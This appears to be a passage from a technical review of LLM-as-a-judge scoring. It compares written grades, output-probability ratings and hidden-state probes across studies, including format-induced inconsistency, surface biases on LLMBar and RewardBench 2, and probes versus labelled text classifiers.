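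Switching from a rating to a yes-or-no question can have a larger effect. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) showed Gemma-3-12B two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. The model rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. The researchers propose that the model forms one judgement and loses some of it while converting it into the requested format. A strict cut-off for "similar" could also explain the two answers, since 3 is the middle of the scale.

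### One judgement, several output branches

To test this, Feldhus and colleagues looked for the parts of five open models that affect a judgement. They used pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers, such as one with a grammatical sentence and one with an ungrammatical one. For each connection inside the model, they estimated how much the expected rating would change if that connection carried the signal from the other prompt. They did this separately for a 1–5 rating and for a question with a yes-or-no or category answer.

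The researchers call the parts that mattered in both formats the "latent evaluator". The parts that mattered in only one format are "task formatters", which include many components in the last layers. For grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, the researchers analysed 17 attention heads, units that move information between tokens. Three mattered in both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for yes-or-no answers.

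Two kinds of intervention support this picture. The first, patching, copies internal values from one run of the model into another. The researchers ran the model on one prompt of a pair and set the most important connections to their values from the other prompt. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, patching at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating. Grammar judgements in Gemma-3-12B, for example, had about 1.46 million candidate connections.

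The second is ablation, which disables components. Gradually disabling the shared connections made ratings collapse. To check whether this broke the whole model, the researchers set the outputs of the shared components to zero and tested the model's knowledge. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on clinical questions fell from 78% to 48%, but disabling an equally large random set of components reduced it to 20%. On a set of factual claims, accuracy rose from 81.5% to 84.0% with the shared components disabled, compared with 48.0% for the random set. The shared components therefore matter less for knowledge than other components do, though the 30-point drop on clinical questions shows that their role isn't limited to judging.

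Gemma-3-12B, the model in the lake example, is the main exception. Disabling its shared components cut its accuracy on clinical questions from 79% to 18%, while disabling random components cut it only to 56%. Its judgements of chatbot answers and Yelp reviews also accounted for two of the four failures in the patching test. In this model, judgement and knowledge seem to depend partly on the same components.

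Feldhus and colleagues also patched across formats: they took the shared components' values from a prompt that led to a high rating and inserted them into a yes-or-no prompt about a different text, which the model would otherwise have answered "no". In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to "yes" in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks and in 66% on the fifth. Across all 24 combinations of model and task, however, it changed more than half of the answers in only 7 combinations and fewer than 10% in 11.

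The researchers conclude that some formatters don't accept the inserted judgement, but they acknowledge that the failures would also occur if those models represented the judgement differently in each format. Another of their tests is ambiguous in the same way. Adding a direction learned from grammar ratings to Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states raised its average rating for logical consistency from 2.75 to 4.94, so the direction worked for an unrelated concept. But a direction learned from yes-or-no questions about similarity didn't raise similarity ratings. The case for a judgement that doesn't depend on the format is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B and much weaker for the other models.

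Patching in the opposite direction shows that a written grade can fail to reflect a change in the expected rating. When the researchers inserted values from a positive yes-or-no answer into a rating prompt, the expected rating rose for most texts in most combinations, though often only slightly. But the written grade reached 4 or 5 in fewer than 7% of cases in all but two combinations.

### No internal score is best everywhere

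If the model's judgement is better than its formatted answer, a score from the hidden states should agree better with people. Feldhus and colleagues tested this on sentence similarity (STS-B), the star ratings of Yelp reviews, and the quality of chatbot answers (RewardBench). They compared written grades and expected ratings with two scores from hidden states. The first came from a ridge regression probe trained on human labels, and the second from a single direction in one attention head, learned from the model's own ratings without human labels. The table shows Spearman correlations with the human labels, averaged over the five models.

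| Dataset | Written grade | Expected rating | Probe | Label-free direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Yelp | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| RewardBench | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

On STS-B, the probe was best for four of the five models. The gain was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.71 with written grades to 0.89 with the probe. This probe learned from graded labels, so its success fits the view that the weak correlations in the study by Girrbach and colleagues were due to good-or-bad labels rather than to probes themselves.

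On Yelp, expected ratings were best for all five models. The prompt asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and the labels were one to five stars, so the model hardly had to convert between scales. The two Qwen2.5 models also did well, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, as would be expected if two-digit grades caused their failures on the scale from 0 to 10.

On RewardBench, expected ratings were best for four of the five models. The probe was trained on only 200 labelled examples, while each hidden state contains roughly 4,000 numbers, and Feldhus and colleagues believe it overfitted. The label-free direction beat written grades for four of the five models, but by at most 0.022. With 200 texts, differences this small may be due to chance.

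Across the three datasets, expected ratings did better than written grades in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Expected ratings also need no labels, so they are the safest first choice for a company that can read the probabilities. A probe could improve on them if the company has enough graded labels and defines urgency differently from the way the model rates it.

### How much a probe varies

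A trained probe always gives the same hidden state the same score, but retraining it on different messages changes its weights and therefore its scores. Girrbach and colleagues noticed "considerable variation over different training runs", which shrank when the good and bad examples differed more clearly.

Probe performance can be steady on familiar data and vary widely on other data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used three random splits of the data to evaluate probes that detect correct answers. The standard deviation of the AUC was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but it was about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B when the probes were tested on a different dataset. With a spread that large, one training run could produce a good probe and the next a nearly useless one.

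A stable AUC doesn't guarantee stable scores for individual messages. Two probes that each put 90% of pairs in the right order can disagree on as many as 20% of the pairs if they make mistakes on different pairs. Sadeghi and Becker found that the choice of layer barely changed the average AUC, but probes on two layers with the same AUC may still rank a particular message differently.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) studied directions that researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. These directions worked more reliably when the differences between the individual training pairs pointed the same way, which suggests checking for the same agreement in probes based on contrast pairs. The finding may not carry over to scoring, but the check takes little work because the company has already computed the differences. A more direct test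 is to train 20 probes on random samples of the labelled messages and measure how much each message's score varies. The average of the 20 scores should also be steadier than the score from any one probe.

### What would settle the dispute

Existing comparisons often change several things at once, such as the scale, the explanation and the way of extracting the score. An experiment that separated these effects would use one open model and texts that many people have graded, including close pairs on which the raters mostly agree. It would test several wordings of the same question, each with a 1–5 scale, a 1–9 scale and a yes-or-no answer. For each prompt, it would record the written grade at temperature 0, the average of ten sampled grades, the score from the output probabilities, and the score of a probe trained on graded labels. The researchers would use the same labels to rescale every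 method's scores, and would retrain the probe on several samples of those labels.

The experiment should measure how far a text's score moves when the wording or format changes, relative to the differences between texts. If Feldhus and colleagues are right, probe scores should move less than written grades do. The experiment should also measure how often internal scores correctly order the pairs that written grades leave tied. If they order only about half of those pairs correctly, their extra precision is noise. If they do clearly better, but the average of ten written grades does equally well, then the information was already available from written grades, though getting it takes more runs.

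## Whether a wrong verdict means the model lacks the information

A judge that ranks a dark-mode request above an outage may never have computed the information it needed, or it may have computed it and lost it before answering. Feldhus and colleagues believe this loss happens when a model converts a judgement into the requested format. The company needs a better model in the first case, but a probe on the same model could be enough in the second.

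In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) investigated whether a wrong verdict means the model lacks the information, using 64 open models and 14 datasets. They trained probes on the hidden states of 50 judges. For 41 of these judges, they also edited the hidden states during a run to see whether the verdict changed.

### Pairs that mislead the judge

Their main test uses the adversarial pairs in LLMBar, a benchmark from *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023). In each of the 319 pairs, one answer follows an instruction and the other doesn't but tends to look better, for example because of its polished tone. Zeng and colleagues discarded candidate pairs that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right, and checked the rest by hand. Two experts agreed on 57 of 60 sampled pairs, so differences in taste can't explain low scores.

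Mukherjee and Sitaram used two kinds of probe. The lens probe gets one number per layer, an estimate of the verdict made by applying the model's output matrix to that layer's hidden state. It learns only 41 parameters for a 40-layer model. The hidden-state probe gets more information, in the form of 48 numbers that summarise the hidden states and are selected by principal component analysis. The table shows average accuracy over the 50 judges.

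| Scorer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verdict, one order | 0.483 |
| Verdict, average of both orders | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Lens probe | 0.758 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.846 |
| Lens probe, surface features removed | 0.610 |
| Hidden-state probe, surface features removed | 0.686 |
| Hidden-state probe, surface features removed, shuffled labels | 0.507 |

Seventy-two percent of the judges did worse than guessing, although the same judges reached a median accuracy of 0.89 on an easy set of pairs. Averaging over both answer orders made the verdicts slightly worse. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time, so position bias pulls accuracy towards 0.50. Averaging removes that bias but leaves the preference for the better-looking answer. Soumik also found that running both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar by 4 to 13 points, but that test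 recorded a tie whenever the two runs disagreed, which discarded some correct verdicts.

Mukherjee and Sitaram didn't have the judges write their verdicts, but compared the probabilities of the possible verdict tokens, even if the model would have begun its answer with another word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this shortcut in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*. Across five sets of runs with Qwen3 models, they found 924 pairs on which the model would not have started with a verdict in both orders. When forced to give a verdict, the model changed its choice with the order on 90% of these pairs, compared with 48% when it could write freely. Accuracy changed much less, by under one percentage point in seven of ten conditions and by 6.7 points at most. The shortcut may therefore exaggerate position bias, but it's unlikely to explain a gap of 39 points on LLMBar.

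### What the controls rule out

Because the shorter answer is right on 80% of the pairs, a probe could do well by learning only length. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured nine surface features, covering length, position, formatting and wording, and used regression to remove their influence from the probe's inputs. Suppose one input tends to rise by 0.2 for every 100 extra words in the first answer compared with the second. If the first answer is 300 words longer and the input is 1.5, the regression subtracts 0.6 for length and leaves 0.9 for the probe.

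This lowered the hidden-state probe's accuracy from 0.846 to 0.686, so nearly half of its lead over guessing depended on the surface features or things that vary with them. The rest can't be due to a simple relationship with those nine features, though a regression can miss more complicated ones. A second control addresses this limitation for length. On a subset of pairs balanced for length, where choosing the shorter answer no longer helps, a probe reached 0.684 and the order-averaged verdict 0.482.

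Shuffling the labels checks whether the probe could score well by fitting noise, given its many inputs, or because information about the test pairs had leaked into its training. In either case, it might still beat chance with shuffled labels, but it reached only 0.507. With the surface features removed, the probe did better with real labels than with shuffled ones for all 50 judges.

None of these controls rules out an unmeasured cue. In 134 of the 319 pairs, the correct answer comes from a small LLaMA model and the wrong one from a stronger model or a person. A probe could learn to give higher scores to the small model's style, and the nine features may capture only part of that style.

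A fairer test would use pairs in which the same model wrote both answers. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes such a set, built to test whether judges detect broken instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u". Each of its 160 prompts has one answer that obeys the instruction and three that don't. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used a language model to propose surface patterns that might give away the preferred answer, then tested them statistically. None of the 95 patterns proposed for this set passed. Mukherjee and Sitaram report accuracy only for RewardBench 2 as a whole. A probe that beat the model's verdict on these 160 prompts would be much better evidence that hidden states contain information about whether an answer is right.

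### Where the probe helped

Mukherjee and Sitaram then compared probes and verdicts on eight benchmarks. For each benchmark, they also trained a classifier that saw only the lengths of the answers. They call its accuracy on held-out pairs the surface-confound score. A score near 0.50 means that length does not predict which answer people prefer.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
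|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
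| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The lens probe beat the one-order verdict on every benchmark, by 0.117 on average, and in 89% of the 400 combinations of judge and benchmark. The average gain was positive in all 21 model families, so a few unusual models don't explain it. But averaging the verdicts over both orders gives 0.048 of that gain without any labels. On the last four benchmarks in the table, the lens probe and the order-averaged verdict differ by less than 0.02, and on JudgeBench and HH-RLHF the order-averaged verdict is slightly ahead.

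The gain over the one-order verdict rises with the surface-confound score (Spearman correlation 0.90). The judges' average accuracy on a benchmark predicts the gain much less well (0.21). Mukherjee and Sitaram conclude that a probe is worth training where surface features are likely to mislead the judge.

One objection is that a company could use length alone. On RewardBench 2, the length classifier beats both probes, and on LLMBar it beats the lens probe but not the hidden-state probe. Mukherjee and Sitaram reply that length predicts the label in these benchmarks by design and that the length classifier is useless elsewhere, citing its 0.52 accuracy on JudgeBench. JudgeBench is a poor example because the probes reach only 0.540 and 0.548 there. MT-Bench supports the reply better because length reaches 0.62 there, compared with 0.697 for the order-averaged verdict and 0.756 for the hidden-state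 probe.

The claim about design fits LLMBar better than RewardBench 2. Malik and colleagues don't describe trying to make length predict the label, but their methods may have done so. In the safety part, the right answer is usually a refusal and the three wrong ones comply with a harmful request. Ravuru and Srivastava found that apologetic refusals in this part were always the preferred answer, and that length and formatting distinguished many wrong answers in the part that tests whether replies stay on topic. Many of the labels also come from model judges or automatic checks, so accuracy on RewardBench 2 doesn't purely measure agreement with people.

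The correlation of 0.90 doesn't show that the probes recovered a lost judgement. The probes learned from labels of the same benchmark, so they could exploit length wherever it predicted the label. A scorer that used only length would produce the same pattern. Subtracting the accuracy of the one-order verdict from the surface-confound score gives "gains" that have a Spearman correlation of 0.93 with that score.

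The gain that remains after removing surface features would be a better test. On LLMBar, the hidden-state probe still beats the verdict by a wide margin. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predict 98% of the labels, and a probe with those features removed beats its shuffled version by only 0.086. If the shuffled version scores near 0.50, as on LLMBar, the probe reaches about 0.59, below the order-averaged verdict's 0.684. This control may be too strict, because removing features that almost determine the label also removes most of what distinguishes good answers from bad ones. Still, the evidence for a hidden correct judgement is much stronger on LLMBar than on RewardBench 2, which has the highest surface-confound score.

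### Decoding a preference and using it

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims. Decodability means a probe can predict the human preference from the hidden states. Causal influence means changing the hidden states changes the verdict. Causal use means the judge used the signal the probe detects to produce its verdict.

A model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) trained probes to predict whether a judge would change its preferred answer if the two answers were swapped. Across four judges, the probes reached AUCs between 0.62 and 0.85 and did better than a baseline built from the judge's stated confidence, output probabilities, choice and answer lengths. Position flips are therefore partly decodable, but this doesn't show that a judge estimates its own position bias, let alone takes the estimate into account.

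The LLMBar results show that the information can be decoded from hidden states. To test whether hidden states also affect the verdict, Mukherjee and Sitaram ran a judge on the same pair in both orders and copied the hidden state at the decision point from one run into the other. They did this at ten depths with 8 to 12 pairs per judge, and recorded the earliest depth at which the copy changed most verdicts. The median was 58% of the way through the model. The judge's output matrix, when applied to earlier layers, first gave the final verdict at a median depth of 91%. In a 40-layer model, these depths are about layers 23 and 36.

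A middle layer can therefore determine the verdict before the output matrix can decode it. But the copied hidden state contains everything the model has computed at that point, including any preference for a position. The experiment shows the middle layers influence the verdict, but not that they do so through a correct judgement of quality.

Other interventions targeted the biases directly. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced the bias by 33 to 54%, while disabling random heads reduced it by about 3%. Disabling heads chosen on one benchmark reduced the bias on others by 51%. Removing a direction that represents length changed the measured length bias from 0.41 to −0.11.

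However, removing the length direction didn't improve agreement with the human labels. If length bias alone were keeping a correct judgement out of the verdict, agreement should have risen. The judge may have other biases that matter as much, or the information the probe finds may not have influenced the verdict at all.

Mukherjee and Sitaram do not settle whether judges use the information a probe finds when they produce a verdict. How early the researchers could change a judge's verdicts was almost uncorrelated with how much that judge gained from a probe (correlation 0.06). Maiya and colleagues found that removing the probe's direction hardly affected the verdicts, but this is only weak evidence that the judges don't use the information.

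Even if the judge doesn't use the information a probe reads, a company can use the probe's confidence to decide which comparisons to send to a person. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured accuracy on the most confident answers, averaged over all possible shares of answers kept. On LLMBar, this average was 0.822 with the probe and 0.431 with the judge's verdict margin, so the judge tended to be most confident when it was wrong. On JudgeBench and HH-RLHF, the judge's margin worked slightly better than the probe.

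Shaik and colleagues' probes could help choose which pairs to run in both orders. The first verdict matched the reference on 60 to 69% of the pairs where the order made no difference, but on only 47 to 51% of those where it did. Shaik and colleagues didn't measure how many runs choosing pairs this way would save.

### Grading one answer at a time

If probes help because surface differences between two answers mislead the judge, they should help less when the judge gets only one answer. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on Samiksha and Pariksha, two sets of answers in Indian languages with 80 human grades each. The table shows average correlations with the human grades.

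| Score | Samiksha, 50 judges | Pariksha, 44 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's grade | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Best layer, chosen on other answers | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Probe | 0.017 | −0.053 |

As predicted, the internal scores had no advantage. But if judges grade poorly only when surface differences mislead them, their grades for single answers should have been reasonably good, and these were unrelated to the human grades. Every method failed, including a probe trained on human grades. The small sample or a problem with the grading task could produce the same result, so this result is a weak test of the explanation. The use of Indian languages alone is unlikely to have caused the failure, because the models in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* did much better on answers in such languages.

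Other researchers have found gains on single answers, among them Lai and colleagues with LAGER, which combines rating logits from all layers. Mukherjee and Sitaram list four differences that might explain the conflict:

- LAGER graded single answers, while most of their own tests compared pairs.
- The texts in the LAGER tests weren't chosen to mislead a judge.
- LAGER can work without training, whereas they trained a probe.
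- The two methods extract different quantities from the model.

The first difference can't explain the failure on Samiksha and Pariksha, since those tests also graded single answers.

Their broader explanation is that internal scores help whenever the final stage of the model introduces the error. That error can come from misleading surface features or from badly calibrated rating probabilities, which Girrbach and colleagues blamed for some poor expected ratings. This explanation would reconcile the results, but it is hard to test without a way to measure final-stage errors separately from the gain from internal scores. The surface-confound score covers only misleading surface features. Feldhus and colleagues' ridge probe, for example, beat written grades on sentence similarity, where the judge wasn't choosing between two answers.

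The company's urgency grades resemble this setting more than they resemble LLMBar. A probe might therefore still improve grades on the 1-to-5 scale, even if the surface-confound score on pairs of messages is low.

### Probes against prompts and fine-tuning

A simpler remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length and position. Mukherjee and Sitaram compared this instruction with a lens probe on six judges and four benchmarks, using 256 human labels for each pairing of judge and benchmark. Average accuracy was 0.568 for the one-order verdict, 0.581 for a majority vote over five sampled verdicts, 0.600 for order averaging, 0.617 for the prompt with this instruction and 0.682 for the probe.

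The probe's whole advantage came from LLMBar and RewardBench 2, where it beat the other methods by 0.17 to 0.21. On JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena, it was 0.01 to 0.05 behind. The comparison also favours the probe in one respect, because voting, order averaging and a fixed instruction don't use the labels.

Fine-tuning does use them. With 256 labels, Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained four judges with LoRA:

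| Method | LLMBar | JudgeBench | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without training | 0.437 | 0.547 | 0.667 |
| Lens probe | 0.774 | 0.537 | 0.592 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.881 | 0.537 | 0.753 |

LoRA was better than the probe on LLMBar and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Neither method helped on JudgeBench. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the probe did worse than the untrained judge, so a company with 256 labels risks getting worse verdicts if it uses a probe.

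A larger experiment gave the opposite ranking. Mukherjee and Sitaram used 3,349 labels to fine-tune all the weights of Mistral-Small-24B and to train a lens probe on the original model. They tested the fine-tuned model and the probe on the same 590 pairs. The two tied at 0.660 on the 47 pairs that came from LLMBar.

| Test pairs | Original judge | Fine-tuned judge | Lens probe |
|---|---|---|---|
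| RewardBench 2 | 0.787 | 0.818 | 0.893 |
| JudgeBench | 0.548 | 0.495 | 0.570 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.716 | 0.569 | 0.707 |
| All 590 pairs | 0.700 | 0.659 | 0.753 |

Fine-tuning mainly taught the judge to answer in the expected format. The share of parseable answers rose from 0.3% to 100%, while accuracy on the safety pairs fell sharply. Mukherjee and Sitaram used standard settings without tuning them, and don't claim that probes beat fine-tuning in general. Since LoRA did better than a probe with far fewer labels, the training recipe probably matters more here than the choice between probes and fine-tuning.

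The researchers also tested whether the probe's verdicts make better training data. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to prefer the better answer in pairs from LLMBar, separately on three sets of labels. Its accuracy on 80 test pairs was 0.463 with the judge's labels, 0.787 with the probe's and 0.825 with the benchmark's own. On RewardBench 2, the probe's labels improved accuracy by at most 0.03 over the judge's.

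### A rule of thumb from eight benchmarks

Mukherjee and Sitaram turn their findings into a procedure. For the company, it would work as follows:

1. Employees label a sample of message pairs by which message is more urgent.
2. The company trains a classifier on the lengths alone. If its cross-validated accuracy is below 0.75, the company uses order-averaged verdicts and stops.
3. Otherwise, it runs the judge on each pair in both orders, saves the hidden states and averages the resulting features.
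4. It trains a probe on the labelled pairs with five-fold cross-validation and repeats the training with shuffled labels as a check.
5. It uses the probe on new pairs and sends the least confident cases to a person.

The labels have to come from the company's own messages. A probe trained on LLMBar and applied to RewardBench 2 lowered accuracy by 0.29, and when the researchers left out each benchmark in turn, the probe beat the verdict on only one of the eight. A probe trained on several datasets did transfer, but gained only 0.03.

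Transfer between judges was somewhat better. On LLMBar, a probe trained on 49 judges raised agreement for the remaining judge by 0.08 without any labels for that judge. It lowered agreement by 0.01 on JudgeBench and by 0.03 on RewardBench 2.

The threshold of 0.75 has much less support than the labelling advice. No benchmark has a surface-confound score between 0.62 and 0.77, so any cut-off in that range would divide the eight benchmarks in the same way. The hidden-state probe also improved on the order-averaged verdict by similar amounts on the benchmarks on either side of this gap, gaining 0.064 on the easy RewardBench pairs, where the rule recommends a probe, and 0.059 on MT-Bench, where it doesn't. Only LLMBar and RewardBench 2 showed large gains.

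Mukherjee and Sitaram found that the relationship was unlikely to arise by chance if the eight benchmarks are independent (p = 0.005). The correlation stayed between 0.86 and 0.96 when they left out any one benchmark. Scores from one run also predicted the gains in a second run (correlation 0.95). But the second run used the same benchmarks, so this result shows that the measurements are repeatable but doesn't show that the rule works on new data. Analysing all 400 combinations of judge and benchmark doesn't solve this problem, because they still contain only eight different surface-confound scores.

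The three benchmarks above the threshold aren't fully independent either. Malik and colleagues based part of RewardBench 2 on LLMBar's method and several of its topics on the first RewardBench. A new, unrelated benchmark with a high score might therefore behave differently.

The surface-confound score also doesn't measure how the judge behaves. If longer messages tend to be more urgent and the judge tends to pick the longer one, the score would be high, but the judge's bias would help it choose correctly. To find out whether length misleads the judge, the company can compare the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer message is more urgent with its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is.

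If the company already runs an open model, it can skip the threshold. The surface-confound score requires the same labelled pairs as the probe, so the company can train the probe and compare it with order-averaged verdicts on held-out pairs. The score is more useful to a company that uses a closed model, which can compute it before deciding whether to set up an open one.

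## Whether the gain comes from the hidden states or from the labels

When a company compares a trained probe with a prompted judge, the probe usually uses hidden states and has also learned from hundreds of labelled messages that the judge never received. Sceptics argue that the labels alone may explain the probe's gain over the judge.

Labels can improve a scorer in ways unrelated to hidden states. From them, a scorer can learn where raters draw the line between urgent and not urgent, and how raters understand the concept. In a dataset of company reports that Hazenoot and colleagues used, the annotators decided that a promise to be "economically, socially and environmentally conscious" was not environmental content. A judge can hardly infer such a rule from a general definition. A scorer can also learn any surface cue that happens to predict the labels.

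Defenders of probes reply that a judge often benefits less than a probe does from the same labels. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, put up to 80 labelled examples into GPT-4o-mini's prompt and found only marginal gains. But even if judges learn poorly from labels, a probe's advantage may not come from the hidden states, because a classifier trained on word counts can learn from labels too.

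### Three concepts in company reports

Hazenoot and colleagues trained probes and several text classifiers on the same labels. For each of three concepts (environmental, social and governance content), three experts had labelled 2,000 sentences from company reports and news articles as yes or no. Their chance-corrected agreement was high, at 0.87 to 0.93. A keyword search had found 500 of the sentences for each concept, including some misleading matches, since a sentence with the word "green" may be about a traffic light.

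The study compared five kinds of scorer:

- The model's own answer is its yes-probability, and counts as "yes" above 0.5. It uses no labels.
- The linear probe uses the hidden states of the same four models.
- The embedding classifier is a logistic regression on the output of Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a model that turns a text into a single vector.
- The word-count classifier is a logistic regression on single words and two-word phrases, with more weight on rarer ones.
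- The fine-tuned classifiers are small language models that the dataset's creators had trained for each concept.

The table gives the range over the four models for the first two, and the better of two models for fine-tuning.

| Scorer | Environmental: accuracy | AUC | Social: accuracy | AUC | Governance: accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 0.864–0.930 | 0.969–0.980 | 0.804–0.836 | 0.860–0.937 | 0.756–0.842 | 0.830–0.861 |
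| Linear probe | 0.943–0.951 | 0.982–0.985 | 0.915–0.922 | 0.972–0.976 | 0.859–0.863 | 0.909–0.913 |
| Embeddings | 0.943 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.836 | 0.918 |
| Word counts | 0.883 | 0.954 | 0.865 | 0.943 | 0.856 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.957 | – | 0.934 | – | 0.897 | – |

The results for the models' own answers come from 500 test sentences, while the probe, embedding and word-count results come from cross-validation over all 2,000. To compare the probes with the models' own answers on the same sentences, the researchers also trained the probes on 1,000 sentences and tested them on those 500. The probes did better in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 6.1 percentage points in accuracy and 0.046 in AUC.

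### A misplaced cut-off or a worse ranking

On environmental text, the models' own answers ranked the sentences almost as well as the probes did. With Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's lead on the shared test sentences was only 0.014 in AUC but 7.4 points in accuracy, which suggests that the model's cut-off was misplaced. The results for concept vectors, a different way of finding directions in hidden states, support this reading. The researchers set the cut-off for these vectors with 500 labelled sentences. For Llama, the first concept vector ranked environmental sentences slightly worse than the model's own answer (0.962 against 0.969), yet it was 3 points more accurate.

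The cut-off also made Gemma-4-31B's own answers less accurate on governance text. About half of the sentences it labeled as governance content were not, and it got 75.6% of the test sentences right, barely more than the roughly 75% it would have got right by answering "no" every time. A better cut-off could raise that accuracy without using hidden states.

Moving the cut-off couldn't raise the AUC, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. On the shared test sentences, the probes' average lead in AUC was about 0.01 for environmental text but more than 0.06 for social and governance text, so the probes ranked the social and governance sentences better.

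This is still not enough to credit the hidden states. The word-count classifier doesn't use them, but with labels it ranked sentences from social and governance text better than any of the four models' own answers did. Those models had up to 31 billion parameters but no labels.

The probe's lead over word counts is therefore more informative than its lead over the judge that used no labels. The best probe was more accurate than word counts by 6.8 points on environmental text, 5.7 on social text and only 0.8 on governance text. Accuracy understates the gap on governance text because 73% of those sentences are negative. The best probe's F1 there was 0.733, and that of word counts was 0.695.

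Embeddings are a stronger baseline, matching the probe on social text and reaching a slightly higher AUC on governance text. Their low governance accuracy again reflects the cut-off, since the classifier flagged 83% of the governance sentences but only 65% of the sentences it flagged were correct. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tested embeddings on another concept. A linear classifier on one model's embeddings beat a fine-tuned version of a different embedding model on one of four datasets, roughly matched it on another and did worse on two.

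These results suggest that the probe may be using a general representation of what a sentence is about, rather than a judgement that the model formed but did not output. They don't mean that the words alone are enough, because an embedding model is also a language model.

### What 100 labels buy

Hazenoot and colleagues also retrained the probes on smaller samples. The table shows accuracy on the 500 test sentences, averaged over the four models.

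| Concept | Own answer | 100 labels | 250 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.908 | 0.911 | 0.928 | 0.937 | 0.944 |
| Social | 0.818 | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.892 | 0.902 |
| Governance | 0.805 | 0.813 | 0.840 | 0.853 | 0.868 |

On social text, 100 labels gave more than half of the improvement that 1,000 labels gave. On the other two concepts, 100 labels gave little improvement, and accuracy was still rising at 1,000.

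The researchers used more labels than the table shows. They chose each probe's pooling method by its accuracy on 500 further labelled sentences, and used all 2,000 to compare prompts for the probes. A company with only 100 labels would have to make both choices with those 100, and might choose less well.

### Presence is easier to check than degree

A yes-or-no label doesn't show how much of a concept a text contains. To test whether scores reflect this amount, Hazenoot and colleagues joined single sentences into paragraphs of ten, with zero to ten sentences about the concept, and checked whether the score rose with the number of those sentences. Probes that averaged the hidden states of all tokens had Spearman correlations between 0.82 and 0.93. The pooling method that had been most accurate on single sentences had correlations between 0.61 and 0.89. The best method for detecting a concept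 may therefore not be the best for measuring how much of it a text contains.

The researchers didn't run this test on the models' own answers or on word counts, and a count of environmental words would probably also rise with the number of environmental sentences. The test also measures quantity rather than intensity. A single sentence reporting an outage is more urgent than five mildly urgent sentences.

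Binary labels can't show whether a scorer measures intensity. Suppose one scorer gives every urgent message the same high score, while another ranks them perfectly from "please fix this today" to "nobody can pay". If both put all the urgent messages above all the others, both get an AUC of 1. Only graded human labels would distinguish them, and Hazenoot and colleagues leave validation against such labels to future work.

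### When the words mislead

The case for hidden states would be stronger if probes kept their lead on texts whose wording suggests the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested this by using probes on Llama-3.1-8B to classify the capabilities that each user request calls for. It compared the probes with text classifiers trained on the same requests and with a prompted model given four examples. An answer counted as correct only if it was right on all three of the study's dimensions.

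| Scorer | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | 94.0% | 60.5% |
| Single words | 83.3% | 38.6% |
| Word sequences | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Embeddings (E5) | 84.1% | 37.3% |
| Model with four examples | 68.0% | – |

The probes' lead over the best text classifier grew from 8 to 22 points, so here the hidden states contained useful information that the text classifiers missed. But the probes also lost a third of their accuracy, which suggests that they had relied partly on the wording.

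A larger comparison found much smaller differences. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect 500 concepts with 144 examples each, using two Gemma models. The average AUC was 0.940 for the probes, 0.929 for a prompted judge without labels and 0.914 for word counts. The judge could give only the grades 0, 1 and 2, which causes ties and may have lowered its AUC. The texts' origin could also have helped the trained methods. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, while the Gemma models wrote those without it, so a classifier could partly succeed by recognising the writer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that word counts exploit statistical biases in such generated text.

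### Control tasks and shuffled labels

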